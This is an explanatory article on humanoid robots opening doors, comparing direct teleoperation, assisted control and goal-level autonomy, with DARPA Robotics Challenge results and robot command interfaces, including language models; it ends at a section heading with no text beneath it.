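# Humanoid robots that open doors on command: autonomy, direct human control and safety

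## What it means to give a humanoid robot a goal instead of steering it

A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and a torso, a shape suited to buildings, tools and doors made for people. Under direct control, also called teleoperation, a person continuously steers the robot's hands, body or steps. With a goal-level command, the person names a result, such as "go through that door", and the robot's software works out the movements. In both cases the person is called the operator, whether they are next to the robot or in another city.

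Steering a humanoid robot through a closed door means choosing every position of its hands, whereas giving it a goal means choosing a behaviour and when to start it. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its door-opening robot with human operators who steer. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's hands with joysticks, while software calculates the joint angles that put each hand where the operator wants it (inverse kinematics). *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal-based approach, used with Nadia, a humanoid at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). The operator selects a door behaviour on a screen, presses a button and watches the robot walk up, grip the handle and go through.

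### Between the command and the motors

A command passes through roughly four layers before a motor turns: the goal, the sub-steps, the whole-body controller and the joints.

Goals can be broad or specific. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the same laboratory, gives "navigate to room C" as a generic instruction and "move hand forward 5 centimeters" as a specific one. To reach a goal, the robot carries out sub-steps, which its software starts and ends itself. Nadia's program for a pull door with a lever handle has more than two dozen sub-steps, including turning the chest, opening the left hand, closing it on the handle, rotating the handle and swinging the door panel. People wrote these sub-steps as a behaviour tree, a structure of actions, conditions and fallbacks that determines what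 the robot does next. Other robots use a learned policy, a neural network trained to map camera images and joint readings to movements, which may not contain a list of sub-steps.

The whole-body controller turns the desired motions of hands, feet and body into joint commands while keeping the robot balanced. These demands can conflict, since reaching for a handle shifts the robot's weight. Nadia's controller reconciles them by solving an optimisation problem to find the joint accelerations that come as close as possible to the requested motions within the limits set by the feet's contact with the ground. At the lowest level, each joint has its own controller that compares the measured angle or torque with the target and adjusts the motor current.

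A person can give commands at several of these layers. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, a survey by Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023), describes a high level at which the operator marks a goal position on a screen and software searches for a path around obstacles. At the low level, the operator supplies a stream of hand, body or foot motions and has to steer around obstacles personally. Lower-level commands also have to arrive more often, over a link with more capacity and less delay.

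*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper with the same title as the dissertation, describes IHMC's newer software for its electric humanoid Alex. The operator can inspect, edit, pause, single-step and trigger the behaviour from a screen, but the program that moves the task forward runs on the robot. If the connection degrades, the robot still has the information it needs to continue or to stop in a controlled way.

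Balance is the job people most rarely take over, and a little arithmetic shows why. The standard simplified model, which Darvish and colleagues set out, treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height z₀ above its support. From the position x of that mass and its velocity v one can compute the capture point:

ξ = x + b·v, where b = √(z₀/g) and g is the acceleration of gravity.

The capture point ξ is roughly the spot on the floor where the robot would need its support in order to come to rest. If the support is at some other point p, the capture point moves away from p at a rate of (ξ − p)/b, so the gap grows faster as it widens. For a mass 0.9 metres up, b is about 0.3 seconds and the gap doubles about every 0.2 seconds. People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see. An operator who sees the robot tipping would therefore react too late, even over a connection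 with no delay, so software on the robot has to shift the pressure under the feet or take a step. Some laboratories link the operator's balance to the robot's with exoskeletons that push on the wearer's torso, but a controller on the robot still computes the joint torques.

### The four phases of a door traversal

In 2024, Calvert and colleagues divided door traversal into approaching the door, grasping and unlatching it, swinging the panel, and walking through the frame. Each phase has its own difficulties, and a mistake in one tends to show up in the next.

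When a humanoid robot walks up to a door, it has to stop where its arm can reach the handle and the door will not hit it. Choosing that spot depends on an estimate of where the handle is. Nadia's software located the handle in the camera image and took the door's orientation from the flat surface behind it. It accepted the result only if the handle and the surface appeared together in at least 60% of the frames within one second. The estimated orientation could still be off by enough that the planned footsteps no longer lined up with the floor, so the team added a correction that snapped the stance back to the ground.

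Unlatching is the most delicate part of opening a door. The handle has a spring, so the hand must keep it turned against the spring's force. Many combinations of hand and handle also need very precise alignment, and IHMC's operators tuned the grasp by trial and error until it worked reliably. When Xue and colleagues trained their robot in simulation, gripping the handle without knowing which way to turn it led to excessive motor torque, high contact forces and a risk of falling. The penalties for these could teach the robot to avoid the handle altogether.

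When the latch releases, the door, which had been rigid, begins to move under the force the robot is already applying. If the release sends the robot's mass forward at 0.3 metres per second, that alone moves the capture point in the pendulum model above by about 9 centimetres, a good part of the length of a foot. The handle also now travels on an arc. If it sits 0.8 metres from the hinge, opening the door by 60 degrees carries it about 0.7 metres out of the frame and 0.4 metres sideways towards the hinge, so a hand that moves in a straight line strains against the door. Many doors also have a closer, a spring that pushes the panel shut again.

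Nadia had trouble walking through doorways because its shoulders were 85% as wide as the opening, and a walking robot sways from side to side as it shifts its weight between its feet. When it took normal steps, its shoulders struck the frame and it fell. The team had it take narrower steps, placed so that its feet straddled the threshold. As it walked through, Nadia also had to keep an arm in the way of the door to stop it from latching again, and use an arm or shoulder to hold off the panel. Calvert describes a run in July 2024 in which Nadia went through two doors in 48 seconds without a pause in its autonomy, then opened the third and fell.

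Those laboratory door frames had no top, which made them easier to walk through than real ones. The builders left it off because Nadia drew its power from a hydraulic pump through a tether and could not survive a fall.

### Why pulling is harder than pushing

At a push door, the robot can keep moving forward because the door swings away from it. A pull door swings through the space where the robot would otherwise stand, so the robot has to stop further back, with its feet staggered off to the handle side, and open the door fully before it can advance. It also has to change hands. In Nadia's program, the left hand turns the handle and pulls the door open, the right hand moves in to block the door, and the left hand lets go and returns to brace against it before the robot starts walking.

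The times support this. The table combines Calvert and colleagues' 2024 results for Nadia with the times they report for two older systems, the humanoid Atlas under human supervision (Banerjee and colleagues) and a small tracked robot with one arm (Axelrod and Huang).

| Robot and door | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 2015 | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 23 s |
| Tracked robot, 2015, knob | 63 s | 128 s |
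| Tracked robot, 2015, lever with closer | 83 s | 118 s |
| Nadia, 2024 | under 20 s | about 10 s longer |

The comparison only works along each row, since the robots, doors and starting positions differ. Within every row, pulling took longer.

It is less clear whether pulling also fails more often. Xue and colleagues call the push lever the simplest of their three door types and describe the pull lever as a longer task in a tighter space. In their comparison of training settings, the best version succeeded on 85.8% of attempts at push levers and 80.8% at pull levers. But Calvert also reports that a four-legged robot with an arm, from Zhang and colleagues, got through one spring-loaded door in 20 of 20 attempts from the pull side and 18 of 20 from the push side. Both failures came after the door was open, when the robot caught on a protruding part of the doorway that was missing from the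 training simulation. Two failures are too few to show which side of that door is harder.

### Levels of autonomy, one sub-step at a time

Between the headset and the "go" button lie intermediate arrangements. In assisted control the operator steers while software corrects or completes part of the movement. One common version, in Darvish and colleagues' account, blends two commands:

u* = (1 − α)·u + α·r

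Here u is the operator's input, r is the motion the software proposes, and u* is the command the robot receives. The weight α is often the software's confidence that it has guessed the operator's target, for instance α = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the robot's hand to that target and D is a cut-off. With a cut-off of 40 centimetres, a hand 10 centimetres from the handle gets three quarters of its command from the software. At 40 centimetres or more, the whole command comes from the operator. The rule gives the software the most control near the target it has picked, even if that target is wrong, as can happen on a double door with two handles side by side.

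Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the sub-steps itself while an operator watches and can intervene. An intervention is any human act during the run that changes what the robot does. The largest kind is a takeover, in which the operator switches to direct control in the middle of the task. Full autonomy means the task does not depend on anyone watching or helping.

Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, offers one published scale. It starts from the levels familiar from self-driving cars, which run from 0, where the machine is purely a tool, to 5, where it needs no human intervention. Li then divides supervised autonomy into four levels of its own:

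- At level 1 a person sets a target state and the robot adjusts itself to reach it, without adapting to its surroundings.
- At level 2 the robot perceives its surroundings and performs simple tasks under continuous, intensive supervision.
- At level 3 it performs complex tasks as well as a person could, still under continuous supervision.
- At level 4 it is as reliable as a human expert and asks for help when it needs it.

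Li describes a simple task as one with explicit rules and a result that the robot can measure, such as grasping an object. Opening a door involves both turning the handle, which fits that description well, and judging whether someone on the far side is about to step into the doorway, which fits it badly.

A single number for the whole robot's autonomy is therefore not very informative. Axelrod and Huang's operator drove the tracked robot to its starting place, told it the type of door and handle, and confirmed that it had found the handle, and the robot did the rest. In a 2023 session, Nadia stood still and opened a push door by itself, using a printed marker to locate the door, and then an operator steered it through. The Atlas team could let the robot detect the door automatically, but for reliability it had a person help with that step at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a 2015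 disaster-response contest. Even in Nadia's 2024 autonomous mode, an operator could start by placing the robot within sight of the door and choosing the behaviour. The robot had some autonomy in all four cases, but the person did a different share of the work in each.

### Home robots

The same mixture of autonomy and human control has reached the consumer market. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, in early 2026 1X was taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid that could open a door on its own but would probably struggle with any task longer than about 30 seconds. For harder chores, the buyer could book a session in which a 1X employee operated the robot remotely. This is a press account rather than a test, and it gives no success rate for opening doors.

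## Choosing how much of the door task to leave to the robot

Direct control needs no program for the task, so it is a natural fallback for chores that a robot cannot yet do alone. In principle, a person can steer a humanoid through any door it is strong enough to open. Doors also expose most of the weaknesses of direct control, which are the best guide to which parts of the task are worth leaving to the robot.

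### Steering through a door

To copy an operator, a robot needs measurements of the operator's movements. A keyboard or joystick is enough for simple commands, but Darvish and colleagues explain that close control of a whole humanoid usually requires more. Suits with motion sensors on the limbs are fast and accurate and work even when one limb hides another, but magnetic fields and slipping sensors disturb their measurements. Cameras require no suit but cannot track a hand behind the body. An exoskeleton, a frame worn on the arms or the whole body, calculates the wearer's posture from its own joint angles.

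Software then maps the measured motion onto a body with different proportions, a step known as retargeting. The headset and joysticks in Xue and colleagues' comparison set only the positions of the hands. Other systems copy the whole body. Li, Tang and Wu (2026), in *TeleGate*, describe one for the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree. A sensor suit supplies a reference angle for every joint, and a neural network running 50 times a second adds a correction that helps the robot keep its balance:

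target angle = reference angle + α × correction

The constant α sets how large the corrections can be. Each motor then pulls its joint towards the target with a torque that grows with the gap between the target angle and the measured one. The network has no access to the operator's future movements, which matter for actions that need preparation, such as a jump. A second network therefore predicts the coming motion from the recent past.

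That torque rule also shows why a handle is hard to work by remote control. The robot's fingers stop when they meet the lever, but the operator's hand meets nothing and keeps moving. The target position moves past the lever, and the robot presses harder as the gap between the target and its fingers grows. If the robot's arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of, say, 500 newtons per metre, an operator who overshoots by four centimetres presses on the lever with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag. With ordinary hand controllers, the operator feels neither this force nor the handle's own spring. Darvish and colleagues call this one-way coupling unilateral. The device can still buzz or squeeze as a hint. Bilateral systems send forces back to the operator's body, but whether they are practical depends on the task and the speed of the link.

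Operators also have trouble judging distance. They usually see the robot's camera image in a headset, and Penco, Momose and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixed Reality Teleoperation Assistance for Direct Control of Humanoids* that this often gives them a poor sense of the surroundings. They cite the finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a teleoperation competition that ended in November 2022, where the judges who operated the robots often lost track of where the robot was and could need several attempts to grasp a bottle. A flat image shows the direction of a door handle much better than its distance, so the hand may close too early or hit the door. At IHMC, the operators of the robot Nadia also get a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from a depth camera and a laser scanner. In it, a yellow "ghost" robot shows the posture the software calculated from their hands.

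Delay makes all of this worse. Suppose the link has a round-trip delay of one second and the operator needs another 0.3 seconds to react. A hand moving at 10 centimetres per second then travels 13 centimetres between touching the door and receiving the command to stop. To keep that distance under one centimetre, the operator has to move the hand at less than 8 millimetres per second, so the last 40 centimetres to the handle take more than 50 seconds.

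Fatigue is harder to measure. To open a door through the robot, the operator has to hold their arms out, concentrate on an imperfect picture and repeat grasps that miss. Darvish and colleagues mention heart-rate monitors as a way to measure fatigue. Penco and colleagues say failed attempts frustrate operators, but they left workload to a later study.

### Letting software finish the reach

Penco and colleagues kept the operator in charge of how the movement starts and let software complete it. First, one expert steered a simulated Nadia to a door handle from various directions, giving 20 demonstrations. The software turned these into a probability distribution over paths, known as a probabilistic movement primitive, in which each path has the form

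y(t) = Φ(t)·w + noise

Here Φ(t) is a fixed set of simple curves and w is the list of weights that mixes them into a path. The demonstrations supply the average weights and how much they vary. When a new operator starts to reach, the software watches roughly the first quarter or third of the movement and adjusts the average path to fit. For a single coordinate at a single moment, the adjustment reduces to

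shift = (observed − average) × s² / (s² + n²)

where s is the spread of the demonstrations at that point and n is the uncertainty of the measurement. If the demonstrations have a spread of 5 centimetres and the measurement is good to 1 centimetre, the path moves 96% of the way to the operator's hand. If the demonstrations also agree to within 1 centimetre, it moves only half the way. So the operator has the most influence where the expert's own movements varied.

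The software also adjusts the path to the detected position of the handle and shows it in the headset as a grey ghost, which the operator can accept or reject. After accepting the path, the operator pushes a joystick forward to move the robot along it and releases the joystick to pause. Near the handle, control passes gradually to an affordance template, a stored sequence of hand positions defined relative to the handle, which guides the grasp and the turn.

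Eight members of IHMC tried the system on the real Nadia. Four were experienced operators, and four had never used virtual reality or steered a robot directly. Each opened the door three times with direct control and three times with assistance, starting once from the left of the door, once from the centre and once from the right. They could make as many attempts as they liked within each trial's 120-second limit. An attempt failed if the robot did not grasp the handle or did not unlock the door after turning it.

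| Group and method | Trials completed | Mean time | Mean failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, direct control | 75.0% | 81.1 s | 1.9 |
| Experts, assisted | 100% | 40.2 s | 0 |
| Newcomers, direct control | 58.3% | 86.6 s | 2.0 |
| Newcomers, assisted | 100% | 43.3 s | 0 |

Each row covers only 12 trials, so without help the newcomers succeeded 7 times and the experts 9 times. The spread that Penco and colleagues report for the newcomers fits one person succeeding three times, one twice and two once. Experience helped surprisingly little with the grasp itself. Under direct control, the experts missed almost as often as people who had never worn a headset, which suggests that the set-up caused more of the trouble than the operators did.

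The result is strong for what Penco and colleagues call a feasibility study, but it has limits. Even if the 24 assisted trials were independent, 24 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. Penco and colleagues do not report the order of the two methods, so practice may have helped whichever came second. All eight participants worked at the laboratory that built the system. Printed markers on the door told the software where the handle was, so some of the gain may come from that information rather than from the completed movement. The trials ended once the door was open, so they did not test walking through it.

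Penco and colleagues found that the software does not adapt if the operator speeds up or slows down midway, and that a first movement far outside the demonstrations can produce a bad path. Neither design weakness caused problems in the door trials, for which the expert had demonstrated a wide range of approaches.

### A contest with a deliberately bad link

The DARPA Robotics Challenge (2012–2015) was a much larger trial of different ways to share the work between robot and operator. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised it after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Robots attempted disaster-response tasks, including opening doors, while their operators worked out of sight.

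DARPA deliberately degraded communications between the operators and their robots. At the Trials in December 2013, the link carried between 100 kilobits and one megabit per second, with delays of 0.1 to 1 second. At the lower rate, a 50-kilobyte image takes four seconds to arrive. Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015) describes harsher limits at the Finals in June 2015. While the robot was indoors, teams had a steady link of 9,600 bits per second and one-second bursts at about 300 megabits per second, with waits of up to 30 seconds between bursts. The steady link could carry thirty 16-bit joint angles 20 times a second, leaving no capacity for images. One burst held about a thousand times as much data as the steady link delivered in half a minute. Most teams therefore studied the images from a burst, told the robot where to stand or put its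 hand, and waited for the next burst to see the result.

These restrictions began only after the robot had opened the door and entered the room. The Finals therefore tested door opening over a good link, and their evidence about bad links comes from the tasks inside, such as turning a valve and drilling through a wall.

Team WPI-CMU, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, divided the door task between a human operator and its Atlas humanoid. *Human-supervised control of the ATLAS humanoid robot for traversing doors* (Banerjee, Long and colleagues, 2015) describes the team's door system, and a Worcester thesis, *Human Supervised Semi-Autonomous Approach for the DARPA Robotics Challenge Door Task* (2015), describes the general method. The operator gave Atlas separate commands instead of a continuous stream of movements, and the robot detected the door, opened it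 and walked through using a mix of automatic and partly automatic steps. Separate commands let a person check one stage before starting the next.

Atlas's time of 7 minutes 40 seconds for the push door would take up about an eighth of the one-hour run allowed in the Finals, and its time for the pull door would take up even more. These totals combine the robot's movements with the time people spent looking and deciding, so they do not show how long the checking took.

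In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) watched 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and all 23 on the course to find out which arrangements worked best. They divided the tasks into subtasks, counted attempts and critical incidents, measured times, and correlated the results with each team's robot, operator strategy, control methods and use of sensor data. Teams did better with a combination of features that included balancing the operator's abilities with the robot's and merging data from several sensors. A later report by the evaluators (Boston Engineering, 2022) adds technique, training and simulating an action before the robot performs it to the list.

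More automation and fewer operators did not always lead to a higher rank in the Finals. According to The Robot Report, the German team NimbRo came fourth with relatively direct control and nine people handling different tasks, one of them in a virtual-reality headset. MIT's team, which had designed its robot to be very autonomous, finished behind NimbRo. Tony Stentz, who led Carnegie Mellon's third-placed team, credited a division of labour in which robot and human each did what they were good at. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, warned in MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA’s Challenge* that the level of automation was still quite limited. Dennis Hong, whose team came 13th, told Computerworld that many teams used little autonomy and that robots with human operators were still faster.

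Hardware also complicates the comparison. Robohub notes that most of the top teams apart from IHMC, which came second, used wheels in some way, and wheels helped greatly on flat floors. A correlation across about twenty teams cannot show whether teams did well because they divided the work well between operator and robot or because their robots were less likely to fall over.

### The team that took work back from its robot

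One team at the 2013 Trials set out to automate as much as it could, but later gave some of the work back to people. It used DRC-Hubo, a humanoid from the Korean institute KAIST, to turn industrial valves, which, like door handles, have to be found, grasped and rotated. Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues (2015) explain what they gave back and why in *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks*.

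Locating the valve was one such job. The team's software could match a model of the valve to distance measurements from the robot's laser scanner if an operator gave it a rough starting position. But the measurements were so sparse that the operator often had to supply several starting positions before the match worked. Placing the model by hand was faster and more accurate.

The operator also chose where the robot should stand. An algorithm could search for foot positions from which the arms would reach the valve, but once DARPA had announced a tidy layout with few obstacles, a skilled operator could find a good spot faster. The operator's choice still relied partly on computation, because the team had used its motion planner beforehand to find suitable distances from the valve.

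The team also tried to detect errors automatically by comparing the robot's movement with a library of successful and unsuccessful movements. In tests on a wheeled robot, this method was right 88% of the time. According to Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues, an experienced person watching the camera images could easily do better, even with slow, poor-quality pictures.

The software still planned and carried out the arm movements. The team tried steering the hands directly as a fallback, but this was significantly slower, so they settled on having operators mark the valve and check a preview of the motion before the robot carried it out.

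They also added more operators, because a single operator could run the system but found it hard to follow the robot, the task and the software at once, especially when something went wrong. With a "captain" responsible for tracking the overall situation and operators confirming each other's commands, simple slips almost disappeared. The group could also work with worse sensor data, because its members could discuss anything they were unsure about.

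This is an experienced team's account of its own development, without a controlled comparison of the alternatives. In its last full test before the Trials, the robot turned all three valves within 30 minutes without intervention. At the Trials it turned two, then lost its balance and fell forward after letting go of the second. Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues suspect that a calibration error, weak balance control and an unexpected slope in the ground caused the fall, which good human perception did not prevent.

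### The price of operator mistakes

People contributed even more to the failures at the 2015 Finals. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected voluntary reports from the teams and studied the videos. Each of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but time pressure did cause operators to make mistakes.

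Carnegie Mellon was involved in two teams that make a natural comparison. One tried to go as fast as possible with CHIMP, a robot with tracks on its limbs that was not supposed to have to worry about falling. CHIMP fell, and its two runs went very differently. The other team, WPI-CMU, chose not to rush. Its two-legged Atlas did not fall on either day and performed in essentially the same way both times, although it finished the first run only about 30 seconds before the hour ran out. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, attributes part of WPI-CMU's success to software that stopped the robot when a fall seemed likely, so patience alone does not explain the difference.

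Atkeson and colleagues conclude that the most cost-effective way to improve robot performance is to improve how people and robots work together, above all by preventing operator errors and making them survivable. They suggest training under realistic conditions and interfaces that show little, offer few choices and allow an "undo". Their ideal is perhaps "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button." The claim about cost is a judgement, because they did not compare the cost of better training with that of better sensors or motors. They had also competed in the contest they were reviewing.

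The teams also reported that operators wanted to move quickly between levels of control, from adjusting a single joint, through placing a hand or a footstep, to choosing a whole task. This is hard to reconcile with simple buttons. Each extra level gives operators another way to rescue a stuck robot, but it also adds controls they could press by mistake.

The same reports show why the robots still needed operators. Behaviours that had worked reliably at the teams' own sites failed when conditions differed slightly. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. In a rehearsal, WPI-CMU's Atlas caught the protective cage around its head on a door frame while stepping through sideways. A person watching can notice such problems even when nobody has written a program for them.

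### Dividing the work by kind

These findings seem to conflict only if automation is treated as a single quantity. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. A system can automate each to a different degree. At a door, capturing a camera image is acquiring information, and working out that a certain shape is a lever 70 centimetres away is analysis. Choosing to open the door now is a decision, and turning the lever is an action.

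Seen this way, the DRC-Hubo team and the more successful Finals teams divided the work similarly. Atkeson and colleagues report that no robot at the Finals was fully steered or fully autonomous. On most teams, a person pointed out the object, software often refined its position, and the robot planned its steps and kept its balance. If all went to plan, locating objects was typically the operator's only job. The DRC-Hubo team mostly returned acquisition, analysis and the checking of results to people, while Penco and colleagues' assistance improved the action. More automation can therefore improve performance in one part of a task while a trained person still does better in another.

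Circumstances account for some of the remaining difference. DRC-Hubo's operators had trained intensively on one task, the rules kept making that task simpler, and a camera feed was always available. Without the practice or the feed, the case for relying on the operators' eyes is weaker. The comparison is also old. By 2024, Nadia could find a door handle in camera images. Calvert's dissertation describes how IHMC's own software progressed from teleoperation in 2014–2015, when the operator placed virtual objects, to fully automatic, repeatable door traversals in 2026. Xue and colleagues' comparison of a learned policy with remote operators is also more recent than any test from the Challenge. It was fair to conclude in 2013 that people locate objects better than software, but anyone choosing a system today should test this again on the actual robot and door.

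When the robot steers its own hand, the operator can no longer knock it into the door frame, but can still mark the wrong handle and have the robot carry out a perfect movement in the wrong place. Leaving the operator only the decisions gives them fewer chances to make a mistake but makes each choice matter more, which is a good reason to show them a preview or have a colleague confirm the command.

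### One door, divided up

The example here is a solid push door with a lever handle and a closer, which opens into an office corridor. The operator is in another building and has had a few hours of practice. The link has a half-second delay and sometimes drops out for several seconds, but the task is not urgent. The table sets out a reasonable division of the work between operator and robot, judged from the evidence above. Its first row covers what happens before the four phases of the traversal.

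| Phase | Who decides | Who acts | Link quality | Time pressure | Can it be undone? | Operator skill | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to open | Operator | Nobody yet; the robot waits | One recent picture is enough | None | Yes | Knowledge of the building and who uses the corridor | High: the door may hit someone out of sight |
| Approach | Robot proposes a handle and a place to stand; operator confirms | Robot | One picture showing the proposal | Low | Yes, by stepping back | Ability to spot a wrong handle | Low at first, but the error carries over into the grasp |
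| Grasp and unlatch | Robot, within a force limit | Robot | Too slow to guide contact | Tenths of a second | Usually, by letting go | Practice helps little: IHMC's experts missed about as often as newcomers | Medium: a damaged hand or handle, or a fall |
| Swing the panel | Robot; operator can halt it | Robot | Too slow to prevent an impact | Tenths of a second | The movement can, an impact cannot | Makes little difference at this speed | High: an injury |
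| Walk through | Operator gives the go-ahead once the far side is visible; robot chooses its steps | Robot | One picture before the first step, then none | Tenths of a second for balance | With difficulty once the robot is in the frame | Judgement of whether the way is clear | High: a fall, or a robot stuck in the doorway |

In this division, the operator never moves the robot's hands but makes or confirms three decisions. If each takes five seconds, including the delay, they add 15 seconds to a traversal that Nadia completed in under 20. On a link like the one inside the Finals building, the operator could wait up to 30 seconds for a fresh picture before each decision. Confirmations also lose their value if the operator stops looking closely before agreeing, a familiar problem when people supervise automation.

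The handle confirmation is the easiest of the three to drop. Once the robot has found the same handle correctly many times, a person adds little by confirming it, and a mistake at that stage means only a few steps backwards. Permission to open is harder to drop because the robot's cameras cannot see through a solid door, however good its software is. An operator may know what the robot doesn't, such as that a meeting next door is about to end, or may be able to check a corridor camera. In an emergency, skipping the handle check may be right because it saves time, but permission to open matters more than usual because people may be running along the corridor.

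The "who acts" column can change too. If the robot has twice failed to turn a stiff or unfamiliar lever, is standing securely and can let go without harm, a practised operator with a good link may do better by taking control of its hand, preferably with assistance for the last few centimetres. With the half-second delay in this example and an operator with only a few hours of practice, it makes more sense to back the robot away from the door and send someone to open it.

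## Giving the command and setting its limits

When a robot chooses its own movements, the operator influences it mainly through the command. The command has to identify the door, state the intended result and set limits on how the robot achieves it. An operator can point at an object and choose an action, state a mission that software breaks into steps, or give an instruction in ordinary language. These methods leave different amounts of detail for the software to fill in.

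### Pointing at the door

Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues describe the MIT team's system for the 2013 DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials in *An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning*. The operator roughly marked an object in the sensor data, and the software fitted an adjustable template to it. When the fit looked right, the operator commanded an action on that object. Each template could hold information prepared in advance, such as where to stand and where to grip.

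Seth Teller, who led the team with Russ Tedrake, explained in Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios* that the operator decided which door to enter and the robot planned the motion. Knowing the type of object simplifies that planning. A valve can only rotate about its axis, so "turn the valve clockwise" leaves the robot little to work out. A door is slightly harder because the robot has to move two joints, the handle and the hinge, in the right order.

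For the 2015 Finals, the team built a new interface called Director. Marion, Fallon and colleagues report in *Director* that the operator only had to click anywhere on the door in a camera image. The software then fitted a model of the door, planned the footsteps and showed them with buttons to accept or reject. The team designed these approval requests so that any member could answer them, but getting the robot out of a failure still took training.

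On the first day of the Finals, MIT's Atlas fell out of the car and damaged its right arm. A single setting switched the one-handed plans to the left hand, but the operator still had to steer six of the ten plans used to get through the door. On the second day, Atlas got through with nine automatically generated plans and no interruption, and opening the door took 228 seconds less. Walking through the open door took about the same time on both days.

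The robot fell from the car because the sequence of commands lacked the step that stopped its ankle from working the throttle before it climbed out. The team had practised driving and getting out many times, but never one straight after the other, because its laboratory was too small. A prepared sequence is designed for a robot in a certain starting state, but choosing the sequence from a menu does not check that the robot is in that state.

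### Stating a mission

The operator for Team TROOPER, which Lockheed Martin led, specified only that the robot should walk through a door and open it with its left hand, according to the company's *Trusted Remote Operation of Proximate Emergency Robots (TROOPER)* (2015). Software built the sub-steps from rules that list the conditions each sub-step needs and the result it produces.

The software worked backwards from the goal. To walk through, the robot needs the door ajar, and it has to unlatch the door before pushing it ajar. Unlatching requires a hand above the handle. To put its hand there, the robot must stand in front of the door, so it must know where the door is. The search stops at a sub-step whose conditions are already met. For the door, this produced nine sub-steps, including some an operator might forget, such as closing the left hand to protect its fingers.

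The software kept checking the conditions while the robot worked, so it could skip sub-steps if a condition came true early or add some if one stopped being true. Opening a door can require such changes. At the 2013 Trials, for example, the door task took place on a gusty day, and Teller said the door swung back and forth.

Where two chains of sub-steps could reach the same goal, the software was to choose the one with the higher confidence. For a goal that the robot had not yet reached, it calculated

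confidence = lowest confidence among the conditions × confidence in the rule

Suppose the three conditions for unlatching a door have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the rule itself has a confidence of 0.9. The formula multiplies the lowest condition confidence by the rule's confidence, giving 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the conditions can fail independently, the chance that all three hold is only 0.68, and multiplying that by the rule's confidence gives 0.62. The formula can therefore be too optimistic when a sub-step depends on several uncertain conditions. The operator approved the chain before it started, and the robot was meant to ask for help if its confidence dropped too low.

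The team did not use the confidence measure at the Finals because it had not had time to find reliable values for the rules. In both runs, the robot found the door and walked up to it automatically, but the operator steered its hand to work the handle. Lockheed Martin admits that under pressure the team went back to teleoperation without giving the autonomous functions a chance to work.

In this design, each rule could specify only one result. A rule for opening a door could specify that the door is open, but not also that a fire barrier is open or that a dog can get out. The operator and the robot also shared a model of the surroundings, in which either could correct the door's position. If the robot began tracking an object whose position the operator had corrected, its own estimate overrode the correction, so in a corridor with several similar doors, the operator needs a way to lock the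 choice of door.

Short commands also work well over poor connections. In its first run, the team failed to send a valve-turning movement over the low-bandwidth link. That night it changed the software so that the operator's computer and the robot each calculated the same movement, and only the start, the goal and the name of the plan had to be sent.

### Using ordinary language

With a language model, the operator can type or say what they want. A vision-language model also takes images, so it can connect "the grey door" with something the camera sees. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, describes a reasoning model of this kind that accepts text, images, video and audio, and can return labelled points and boxes showing where objects are. The model splits an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl" into finding, grasping and placing, then calls the robot's functions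 or runs code it has generated.

Google (2026) announced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026), it can also call a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that turns images and a worded instruction into movement. Google has since announced newer versions. The references in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) include a July 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics ER 2, and those in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) include one from the same month for Gemini Robotics 2, with "whole-body intelligence".

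The form of the instruction that the reasoning model sends to the part that moves the robot determines what anyone can check. A function call might contain the name of an action, a door number and a force limit, which ordinary software can compare with a list before the robot moves. A worded instruction, such as "open the grey door", is readable but may omit a condition. For example, if the operator said "open the grey door if nobody is behind it", the reasoning model might pass on only the first four words. If developers train two models together and pass internal numbers between them, an operator cannot read the instruction.

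*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that vision-language-action models are sensitive to rephrasing and can ignore an instruction altogether. A robot that responds correctly to "open the door" may not respond correctly to "get the door".

A language model can also have a smaller role. Between 2024 and 2026, Calvert and colleagues added one to IHMC's software. One of its uses is as a condition in the behaviour tree, where it helps determine which branch the robot takes.

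### SayCan and the missing permission

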